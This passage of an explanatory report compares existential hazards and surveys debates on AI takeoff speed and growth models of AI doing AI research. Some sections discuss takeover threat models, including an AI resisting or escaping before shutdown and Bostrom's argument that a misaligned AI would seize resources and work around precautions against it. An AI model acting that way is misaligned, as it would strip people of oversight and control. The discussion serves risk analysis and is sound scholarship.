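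They decided not to rank the six hazards by probability. They argued that the evidence was too thin and the hazards too different, so a single scale "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They expected asteroid and supervolcano risk to stay level or fall over the next decade and the other four risks to rise, though they had little confidence in how much AI risk would change. They found no compelling evidence that AI might take control from humanity within 30 years. But they wrote this before AI systems began to prove famous conjectures and complete a day's programming work unaided. These achievements make a 30-year forecast from 2024 less reassuring, though they don't show that a takeover is likely.

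Michael Vermeer, another RAND scientist, looked only at extinction. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, he found that AI could cause human extinction, but only with extreme difficulty, and that pandemics are more likely to cause it than nuclear war or climate change. Nuclear war ranks low by this measure because even a war that killed billions might leave survivors, but it could easily rank higher by expected deaths.

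More recent comparisons use a different question again. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), over 1,300 leaders and experts chose which of 33 risks was most likely to cause a material crisis that year. Economic confrontation between states got the most votes, followed by armed conflict between states. The bursting of an asset bubble ranked above nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which in turn ranked above natural disasters unrelated to weather. A supervolcano could hardly rank high in this survey, however many people it might kill, because an eruption is so unlikely in any given year.

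According to a digest by Atelier Horizons, the adverse outcomes of AI rank 30th on the Forum's short-term list but fifth on its ten-year list, the largest jump of any risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that forecasters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. They included AI experts and people with strong records in forecasting competitions. This does not mean they thought an existential catastrophe was more likely than not.

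### A frequency for volcanoes but not for AI

No supereruption has happened in recorded history, but scientists can estimate how often they occur. These eruptions throw out about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, at least a hundred times as much as Mount Pinatubo did in 1991. They also release sulphur, which settles on polar ice. If matching sulphur layers appear in Greenland and Antarctica, the eruption was large enough to affect the whole planet.

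Willis and colleagues cite a study of this ice by Jiamei Lin and others, who found three eruptions of that size between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago. A rough calculation goes like this:

1. The period lasted 51,000 years, so three eruptions mean one every 17,000 years on average. Lin's own, more careful figure is 14,300.
2. Geologists who count deposits in rock, and allow for those that have eroded or lie buried, also get about 17,000 years. Willis and colleagues settle on 15,000.
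3. If eruptions happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next century is 1 − e^(−100/15,000), or about 0.7%.

Three is so small a count that quite different rates could have produced it by chance. The 95% interval for the average gap runs from about 6,000 to 82,000 years, which is wide but still rules out a supereruption every century. The estimate has also changed as methods improved, since some older counts from rock put the gap at hundreds of thousands of years.

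Now try the same with an AI takeover. There have been none, so the most that statistics can offer is an upper limit. Let p be the chance of a takeover in any one year. The limit is the value of p at which n quiet years in a row would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, gives 70 years without an event and an upper limit of about 4% a year. Starting instead from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 leaves only four years and raises the limit to 53%. If only years with a superintelligence count, n is zero and the data don't rule out any annual probability.

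The starting date determines the answer, and no date is really right, because the calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year. That is reasonable for volcanoes, which work much as they did 50,000 years ago. But the computers of 1960 could not have taken over, so the absence of a takeover then is not evidence about the risk in 2030. Forecasters have to argue from what AI systems can do and how they behave.

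Even for volcanoes, knowing how often supereruptions happen doesn't establish how likely one is to cause an existential catastrophe. If Ord's 0.01% chance of an existential catastrophe and the 0.7% chance of an eruption are both right, about one supereruption in 70 would be existential, a ratio based on judgement rather than a count of past events. Willis and colleagues expect the cooling after a supereruption to kill hundreds of millions to billions of people, mostly by destroying harvests, but they have low confidence in this range because so little research exists.

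Humanity has survived such eruptions, including Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, but the survivors of Toba were hunter-gatherers. Their survival doesn't tell us what a lost harvest would do to eight billion people who depend on farming and trade. Seth Baum (2022), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, finds flaws in the general argument that past survival makes natural hazards insignificant.

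### The hazards compared

The table sets five hazards side by side.

| | Supervolcano | Severe pandemic | Nuclear war | Financial crisis | Uncontrolled superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past record | About one eruption in 15,000 years | Many, including the Black Death | Two bombs in 1945, no exchange since | Many | None |
| Warning | Weeks to years | Days to months | Perhaps a long crisis, then minutes | Weakness may show, but not the date | Disputed |
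| Cause | Nature | Nature, accident or attack | Rivalry between states, or error | Feedback in markets | Feedback in AI research, rivalry, and the machine's own aims |
| Limits on damage | Most climate effects fade within a few years | Immunity, vaccines, isolation | Size of arsenals, restraint by leaders | Central banks, and factories that still work | No agreed limit |
| Recovery | Decades for vegetation | About two centuries for Europe's population after the Black Death | Unknown after a large war | Usually years | Perhaps never |
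| Benefits from the same source | None to speak of | Medical research | Deterrence, though people dispute it | Credit and investment | Potentially enormous |

The last row shows why AI poses quite a different policy problem from volcanoes. If engineers found a safe way to prevent supereruptions, nobody would have a reason to object. Preventing advanced AI would mean giving up its benefits, which might include better ways to detect asteroids and stop pandemics. Willis and colleagues therefore use net risk, which weighs the harm that remains after precautions against the benefits of the technology. The benefits also make the hazard harder to control, because they give companies and governments a reason to keep building.

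A disaster can bring benefits even if its cause has none. Noy and Uher report that real wages roughly doubled in most European countries in the century after the Black Death, because workers were scarce. In Egypt, however, the same plague left too few people to maintain the irrigation system, and the rural economy collapsed. Casti's idea that catastrophe renews society therefore holds in some places but not others, and only survivors benefit.

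Warning of a disaster helps only if people can act on it. Noy and Uher cite an estimate that a once-in-a-century solar storm would cost the British economy £2.9 billion with existing forecasts and £0.9 billion with better ones. Operators who know a storm is coming can protect the grid. With AI, the length of the warning depends on takeoff speed, and how much it helps depends on whether people have prepared a response.

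AI is also hard to treat as a separate category of risk because it can contribute to other disasters. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, describes three paths from AI to global catastrophe. People might use AI to fight more destructive wars, AI might speed up dangerous sciences faster than governments can respond, or people might lose control of a highly capable system. A nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning belongs in two categories, as does a pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI's help. A ranking that treats the categories as separate either counts these disasters twice or assigns them arbitrarily. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* partly avoids the problem with a narrower chapter on AI in military decision-making, alongside chapters on weapons of mass destruction, climate change, ecological collapse and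 asteroids.

### Panics, launch orders and earthquakes

Bank runs look like the best financial analogy for an intelligence explosion, because each round drives the next. Some depositors fear that a bank will fail and withdraw their money. To pay them, the bank sells assets quickly at low prices. The losses make the fear more reasonable, so more people withdraw. The panic then spreads to other banks that hold similar assets, because they now look weak too.

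A central bank can often stop a bank run because it can create the money that depositors want. If they believe it will lend as much as necessary, most have no reason to rush to withdraw their deposits. This doesn't always work, since a central bank can't make bad loans good, and the Depression dragged on despite heavy government intervention. But no institution has a comparable remedy for runaway AI research. Governments could cut off chips or electricity, but every country with an advanced program would have to agree and act before an AI could resist or escape.

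Bank runs also end by themselves when the money is gone, and AI research could similarly run short of chips, energy or ideas. *Trust and Cooperation* criticizes people who compare AI with the sudden rise of an exponential curve for paying less attention to how scarce resources damp growth. That is a fair criticism of the analogy, but damping makes people safer only if it takes effect early enough, because growth that levels off far above human ability would still leave a superintelligence.

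Markets provide some small examples of automation going wrong. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in a day because of a fault in its new software. The loss badly damaged the firm but hardly affected the world economy, and people could still turn the program off.

Nuclear war is a better comparison for a race to build AI than for the AI itself. Only a few leaders can order a nuclear attack. Their rivals know who they are and can contact them or threaten things they value. Inspectors can also count missiles. The leading AI companies are similarly few and easy to identify, and their data centres are hard to hide. If the danger comes from rivals who cut corners to win, as in the arms race that Vinge feared, treaties and inspections are natural first steps.

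Deterrence would be much harder to apply to a superintelligence, because a threat works only if one knows what the other side wants to keep. Willis and colleagues think an AI that launches missiles by itself is less likely than a more ordinary danger, in which a system that helps leaders make decisions wrongly reports an attack and they retaliate. *Trust and Cooperation* similarly argues that the danger comes from power rather than intelligence, since even a fairly stupid AI could do terrible damage if it controlled nuclear weapons. Keeping AI away from launch decisions is a sensible precaution whether or not a singularity ever comes.

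Earthquakes, unlike AI, have no aims, so they do not shift to weaker buildings when engineers strengthen others. Noy and Uher set out Bostrom's argument that almost any goal would give a sufficiently capable AI a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from interfering. If he is right, a misaligned AI would look for ways around the precautions against it. Viruses are an intermediate case because they have no aims, but the variants that escape immunity spread best, so defences against them become less effective over time.

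Having aims can also make a hazard less dangerous. Engineers can try to give an AI good goals, which they can't do with a volcano, and they have some success with today's systems. The earthquake analogy therefore leaves out both the main reason to fear superintelligence and the main hope of making it safe.

### Whether to rank at all

Governments have limited money and attention, so they rank hazards even when they publish no list. An open comparison can show where a little money would do a lot of good. Noy and Uher cite an estimate that worldwide volcano monitoring would cost $370 million a year and bring benefits worth at least ten times as much. Bostrom argues that reducing an existential risk helps everyone, including people who pay nothing towards it, so markets are likely to provide too little protection. Noy and Uher could find no estimates of what AI precautions would cost or save,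 a gap that a comparison can at least expose.

The best case against such lists comes from Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. They object that researchers concentrate on sudden events that could kill everyone directly, and neglect slower and less direct routes to the same end. They suggest treating an existential risk as a product:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

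A hazard is an outside source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in society, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach that weakness. A solar storm in 1859 hit a society that barely used electricity. The same storm would be far more dangerous now because dependence on electricity has made society more vulnerable.

Liu and colleagues argue that automated cyberattacks, propaganda and lost jobs could together weaken trust and cooperation until governments could no longer handle a pandemic or a war scare, though none of the three would probably appear on a list of ways to end the world. They also worry that a simple remedy, such as funding technical research on AI safety, might let politicians feel they had dealt with the whole problem.

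Their formula is no easier to calculate than the probabilities it would replace, and almost anything that weakens society could count as a vulnerability. A list that included all of these would not help anyone choose priorities. But their objection is strong for AI in particular, because AI can change several terms in the formula at once. In one of their examples, AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, help a dictator crush opposition, and reveal hidden nuclear weapons, which would make a first strike more tempting.

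Willis and colleagues report that some critics think talk of extinction takes attention away from harm that AI already does, for example to privacy and equality. A rule that requires testing before release could help with both concerns, but they may still compete for officials' limited time.

Surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 both gave a median 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction. A similar survey in 2019 gave 2%. The agreement between 2016 and 2022 shows that opinion was fairly stable, but people can agree on a number for years without having any evidence for it. The Oxford survey put the chance of extinction from a natural pandemic before 2100 at 0.05%, which is falsely precise because nobody at the conference could have distinguished that from 0.5%.

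## How takeoff speed replaced the singularity in AI research

How much warning people would get before a superintelligence depends on how fast AI improves, and on whether one machine pulls ahead or many improve together. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about both points in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that suddenly becomes far more capable than everything around it.

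Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would have almost unprecedented effects. They disagreed most about how likely a single hand-written program was to go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%.

### Hanson's jumps in growth

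Hanson argued from economic history. His *Economics Of The Singularity*, written for IEEE Spectrum earlier in 2008, divided the human past into eras of roughly steady exponential growth with abrupt changes between them. He called each change a singularity, meaning an overwhelming departure from earlier trends rather than a point where some quantity becomes infinite.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
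|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | A week to a month | |

The hunting figure is based on Hanson's estimate that the population rose from about 10,000 to 4 million in two million years, or nearly nine doublings. The last row is faster than his pattern implies, since fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks.

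He thought only a cheap substitute for human workers could cause another jump, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Even a revolution in manufacturing would directly affect less than a tenth of the American economy. He expected the substitute to be whole brain emulation, which means scanning a person's brain and running a working copy of it on a computer. Companies could then train one emulated worker and copy it. The copies would not need to be smarter than people. If the change followed the pattern of the Industrial Revolution, world output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

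Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting gradual change, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. This fits Hanson's view of how single technologies improve, but the transition he forecasts for the economy as a whole is not a gentle one.

The forecast rests on two jumps, since Hanson considered any earlier ones very speculative. Kremer saw the same history as one hyperbolic curve, and reliable figures from before 1800 are so scarce that it is hard to tell a smooth curve from a series of jumps. Hanson put the chance that the series would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

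### Yudkowsky's self-improving machine

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was extrapolating from the wrong trend. In every earlier speed-up, he argued, whatever did the inventing stayed almost the same. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but its products rarely improved natural selection itself, with exceptions such as sex. People developed writing and science but still think with the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own program would also improve itself.

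He compared this to pushing a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If its speed is proportional to the distance it has covered, the distance grows exponentially. But exponential growth can be slow, and Yudkowsky was predicting a rise over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". To support that prediction, he needed to know how much each improvement helps with the next, and he had no measurement of this.

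Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction gave him a reason to expect AI to improve very little below some threshold and explosively above it. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 more, the reaction shrinks to about a four-hundredth of its size after ten thousand rounds. With an average of 1.0006, it grows about four-hundredfold.

His evidence came largely from evolution. He pointed out that chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA and much of the brain's layout, but nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. A modest change in design had apparently made a vast difference in ability. He also argued that improvements to a mind need not get much harder to find, because natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on human ancestors and each step had not taken exponentially longer than the last.

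Both points are suggestive, but they concern a single lineage, which people chose because they know how it turned out. Paul Christiano later also objected that evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability. Engineers try to make every generation of AI useful, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain until the last moment.

Hanson mainly objected that Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which nobody had tested on other cases, whereas thousands of researchers had worked on theories of economic growth. He also thought some of the theory's claims about the past could be checked. Yudkowsky ranked writing and science among the greatest accelerators, but in Hanson's data the jumps in growth came with farming and industry, and writing had no visible effect on the growth rate.

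Hanson's best counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that a team should build tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen the future of computing in detail and had a loop of self-improvement, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which mostly come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better software did not make the team smarter.

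Hanson mainly doubted that Yudkowsky's scenario would be local, with one machine outgrowing the rest of the world, while most others who rejected it doubted its speed. He listed conditions that would keep competitors at similar levels, such as leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products. A single winner is more likely if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if early success makes later success easier.

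### Events since the debate

Today's AI came from neural networks, not from brain emulation or a hand-written program. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that neural networks became general faster and earlier than he had argued they would.

The record is mixed, as shown by Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange about Cyc, a project whose staff had typed in millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge since the 1980s. Hanson admired Cyc and thought that a large stock of knowledge might matter more than a clever design. Yudkowsky called its contents fake knowledge and thought the project was hopeless even with a million programmers. He was right about Cyc, which never became a general AI. But today's systems depend on absorbing a vast amount of content, as Hanson suspected, though they learn it instead of having it typed in.

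Events so far favour Hanson on locality. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, in 2017, and rival companies built on it. Several companies now produce models of broadly similar ability, using data centres that no small team could afford. Events also count against Yudkowsky's flat curve. He wrote in 2008 that a weak AI "does nothing" to improve itself, but programs that can't yet run AI research alone already help with it, for example by writing code.

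Yudkowsky can still reply that no AI has crossed his threshold while people remain involved in improving AI. Hanson's forecast is untested too, because world output grows by only about 3% a year.

### Chalmers's argument

Neither had set out the argument in a form that a philosopher could check line by line. David Chalmers, who is best known for his work on consciousness, did so in a journal article that grew out of a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three terms. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

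1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so even a forecaster who expects slow progress could accept the conclusion. Every line of the argument carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

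Chalmers defended the opening premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people should eventually be able to emulate any machine. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

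The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Conceiving children is not extendible, because doing it better does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation may not be either, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. He expected machine learning to be extendible, and this has held up well. For more than a decade, developers have repeatedly made neural networks more capable with better training methods, more data and more computing power.

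The last step, from AI+ to AI++, is Good's intelligence explosion. It requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

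Chalmers recognised that such calculations depend on how intelligence is measured. If one measure rises by 10% at each step, its logarithm rises by a constant amount. He therefore required a measure that fits ordinary judgements of intelligence, a reasonable but vague requirement. He also offered a version of the argument that does not need general intelligence. If programming ability helps to create systems with more programming ability, and scientific ability tends to rise with it, both would grow explosively. This version suits AI better, since programs can be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, but it leaves open which abilities rise together.

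He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the argument, but that if no explosion happened, the most likely reason would be a lack of will. When he raised the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to stop an explosion, for fear that another country would get there first.

Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis with one historical comparison, between Alan Turing and an average person. The difference in their abilities was relatively small, he wrote, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 commentaries on the article and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this thesis.

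### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, took up the point a decade later. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he accepts for the sake of argument that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect rapid growth to continue until they are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. World population also grew hyperbolically, but only for a time. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of an earlier version (2022), but "undersupported" in the published version, a claim that is easier to defend.

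He begins with the burden of proof, since a claim of such extreme growth needs unusually good evidence, and then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** Drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after inflation, and less than one in the 2000s. Keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort.
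- **One bottleneck is enough.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster.
- **Physical limits.** New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and transistors are only about ten atoms across.
- **Performance lags behind computing power.** In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements.

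Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison with Turing relies on a single moment near the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that it confuses intelligence with skill in design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

Nick Bostrom had given a different defence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He proposed that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further progress. In one example, capability first doubles every 18 months under steady human effort. Once the AI contributes as much effort as its makers, capability doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months, just as in Moravec's model. Bostrom took the initial 18-month doubling time from Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad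 replies that the effort behind Moore's law was far from steady, and that more transistors do not make a computer proportionately more intelligent. If they did, the best chips of 2022 would be 33 million times more intelligent than those of 1972.

Thorstad is right about the history, and his criticism of the Turing comparison is damaging. His argument about performance is weaker because it depends on the choice of scale, as Chalmers had warned. Chess ratings use a kind of logarithmic scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A player who gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Neither scale measures how good a program would be at designing AI.

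Diminishing returns alone don't determine whether an intelligence explosion would happen. They slow progress for a given amount of research, but AI could also do far more research. Thorstad notes that many models of an intelligence explosion already allow for ideas becoming harder to find. Working out whether the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty requires growth equations as well as history. He also grants that falling research productivity may not prevent "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A tenfold speed-up that then hit a bottleneck would fall short of unlimited growth, but it would still fit a decade of research into a year.

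A more recent argument is that experiments are the bottleneck. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates researchers who choose which ideas to test. A cleverer researcher picks better ideas, but each test takes just as long. A researcher who always spots a productive idea is at most ten times faster than one who spots one a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses. When each test takes 100 times as long, as it might in a physical laboratory, even the researcher who always spots a productive idea takes about 95 times as long to finish.

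The cap of ten follows from Luuk's assumptions that the simulated researchers can't design quicker tests or run thousands at once, though a superintelligence might do both. The simulation's results on permissions are more convincing. When some steps need an approval that takes the same time for everyone, a superintelligent researcher's advantage over an ordinary one falls from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in the digital case. Luuk accepts that purely digital work avoids much of this delay. AI research is largely digital, although large training runs still take weeks or months.

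### Why researchers dropped the word

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute said it had agreed to change its name when Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit, so that people would stop confusing the two organisations.

The new name also suited the institute's work on AI safety better, since most people by then associated "singularity" with Kurzweil's forecasts. When the institute published the 2008 debate as a book later that year, one of Yudkowsky's chapters was titled "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", though the web address of the original post still ends in "optimization and the singularity". In a technical report from the same year, Yudkowsky distinguished Good's intelligence explosion from a general speed-up of the economy, which people often called a singularity too.

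In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that people had used "singularity" confusedly in many different senses, and that it had picked up utopian and almost religious overtones that had nothing to do with his argument. He preferred "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff", a word Vinge had already used.

"Takeoff speed" never fully replaced "singularity" in AI research. Chalmers kept the older term but restricted it to Good's intelligence explosion, and Thorstad was still using it in 2024, partly because the people he criticised had made it famous. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, observes that technical writers now prefer terms such as "frontier AI" and "transformative AI", which they can tie more closely to measurable abilities. Dropping "singularity" removed its overtones but not the confusion, because researchers went on to define takeoff speed in several incompatible ways.

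### Three definitions of takeoff speed

Bostrom (2014) sorts takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He chose these ranges based on how much people could do in that time. In a fast takeoff they could hardly react, while a slow one, which he thought unlikely, would give governments time to try out new policies and institutions.

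The ranges leave out weeks, although Yudkowsky had written in 2008 of self-improvement reaching superintelligence in "weeks or less". A larger problem is that the start and end points, human-level AI and superintelligence, are both vague. An AI may reach human level in mathematics years before it does in plumbing, and Bostrom used "superintelligence" for anything from a mind well above individual people to one far beyond all of humanity combined.

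In *Takeoff speeds*, posted on 24 February 2018, Christiano defined takeoff speed by world output, which economists already measure, instead of by intelligence. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even the slow case would be extraordinary.

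Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the finished one. Somebody should therefore build very powerful AI before anybody builds incredibly powerful AI, and the earlier AI would already transform the economy. Some historical evidence supports this view. AI Impacts looked for times when world output had doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC, so even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard.

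A slow takeoff can still be abrupt. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a hypothetical AI that produces the same goods as people and triples its output every year. Total output first doubles in one year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from about 1% to 100% of human output, and with a little growth in human output the total more than doubles. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though annual growth rises from a few per cent to 100% in four years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the takeoff would be fast.

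Yudkowsky doubted that the test would detect what he feared. He expected economic growth to stay ordinary until a superintelligence killed everyone, and the economy could not double after that.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined takeoff in terms of AI's abilities in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. He defined it as the time from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, to when it could do all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably hand over the work within about a year, whether or not they actually do.

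Davidson expresses takeoff speed as a number of years instead of a label, and in 2023 his central estimate was about three. The period he counts ends when AI can do every cognitive task that people can do, which is roughly when Bostrom's begins.

### One invented trajectory

The table describes an imaginary future. World output is 100 at the start of 2036.

| Date | What AI can do | World output |
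|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | 20% of cognitive tasks | 78 |
| 1 January 2036 | 60% | 100 |
| 1 January 2038 | 80% | 138 |
| 1 January 2040 | 100%, or human level | 224 |
| 5 January 2040 | Superintelligence | About 226 |
| 1 January 2041 | Superintelligence | 561 |

This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's definition, because AI goes from human level to superintelligence in four days. It is slow by Christiano's definition, because output more than doubles in the four years to 2040 and doesn't double within a single year until about the time superintelligence arrives. It lasts ten years by Davidson's definition, more than three times his central estimate.

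In another scenario, strict rules and cautious companies keep AI out of most workplaces until 2040. Its abilities improve on the same dates as before, but output grows by only 3% a year and then more than doubles in 2040. Bostrom's and Davidson's answers stay the same, while Christiano's changes from slow to fast. Because his test measures how much people use AI as well as what it can do, it is a good guide to visible upheaval but can't be relied on to show danger from abilities that aren't yet widely used.

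In either version, a government that waited for human-level AI would have four days to prepare, while one that started preparing when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks would have ten years before AI reached human level.

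## Growth models of AI that does AI research

How long a takeoff lasts depends largely on what happens when AI does most of the research that improves AI. Economists have a standard equation for weighing the extra research against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They developed it for human inventors and have recently adapted it to AI.

The equation produces a finite-time singularity with fairly ordinary numbers. Small changes to those numbers remove the singularity. Modeling research more realistically, with improvements that come in steps instead of a smooth flow, can also remove it.

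### The standard equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that technology advances according to

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed of progress. The symbols on the right are:

- **A**, the level of technology. In models of AI it usually means the efficiency of software, so if A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work.
- **L**, the amount of research labour.
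- **δ**, the productivity of each researcher, a constant that sets the overall pace.
- **λ**, how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is normally below 1. At 0.6, doubling their number speeds up progress by about half.
- **β**, how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth once A has quadrupled.

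With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent p is 1 − β. This is below 1, so the percentage growth rate falls as technology improves. In Jones's model, technology can still grow steadily if the number of researchers keeps growing.

Now suppose that AI can do all the research. A company's research labour is then the number of AI researchers it can run, which is proportional to its computing power, C, times the efficiency of its software. In suitable units, L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes

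dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, p is now 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, that is, whenever the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

In all three cases in the table, compute is fixed, efficiency starts at 1, and the initial growth rate is 100% a year, compounded continuously.

| Year | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
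| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | Infinite |

Efficiency becomes infinite after ten years if p = 1.1, but never does if p = 0.9. Yet after the first year, efficiency in the fastest case is only about a tenth higher than in the slowest, a gap that the usual errors in measuring AI progress would easily hide. Even in the slowest case, efficiency rises about a thousandfold in ten years.

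Papers on this subject use the letter r for two different quantities. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses it in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) for a quantity that equals the ratio λ/β in Jones's equation. The exponent is above 1 exactly when the ratio is, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2.

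Ord also points out that the equation describes what he calls a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Because A measures efficiency, the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He treats this as a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### How strong the feedback is

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from historical data. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, the ratio is 1.5, and progress would accelerate once AI did the research.

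Forethought collects estimates for several kinds of software. The estimated ratio is about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) and 3.5 for problem solvers. For AI software as a whole, it cites a central estimate of 1.2 by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The model's results vary widely across that range. If λ is 0.6 and growth again starts at 100% a year, a ratio of 0.4 raises efficiency only about thirteenfold in ten years. At a ratio of 1.2, efficiency becomes infinite after ten years, and at 3.6 it does so after two years and four months. Forethought gives a chance of about 50% that better software alone would make progress accelerate, which seems reasonable given such scattered evidence.

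Besides writing better software, AI could improve AI by designing better chips or running the robots that build chip factories. Forethought thinks these two loops are more likely to accelerate than the software loop, with chances of about 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. Robots can build more robots, so doubling the inputs to production roughly doubles the output even without new ideas. With all three loops working together, Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 90%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

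How much progress speeds up at the start doesn't determine whether it keeps accelerating. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Progress could therefore jump to a much higher speed and then, if p is below 1, gradually slow down.

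### A singularity within six years

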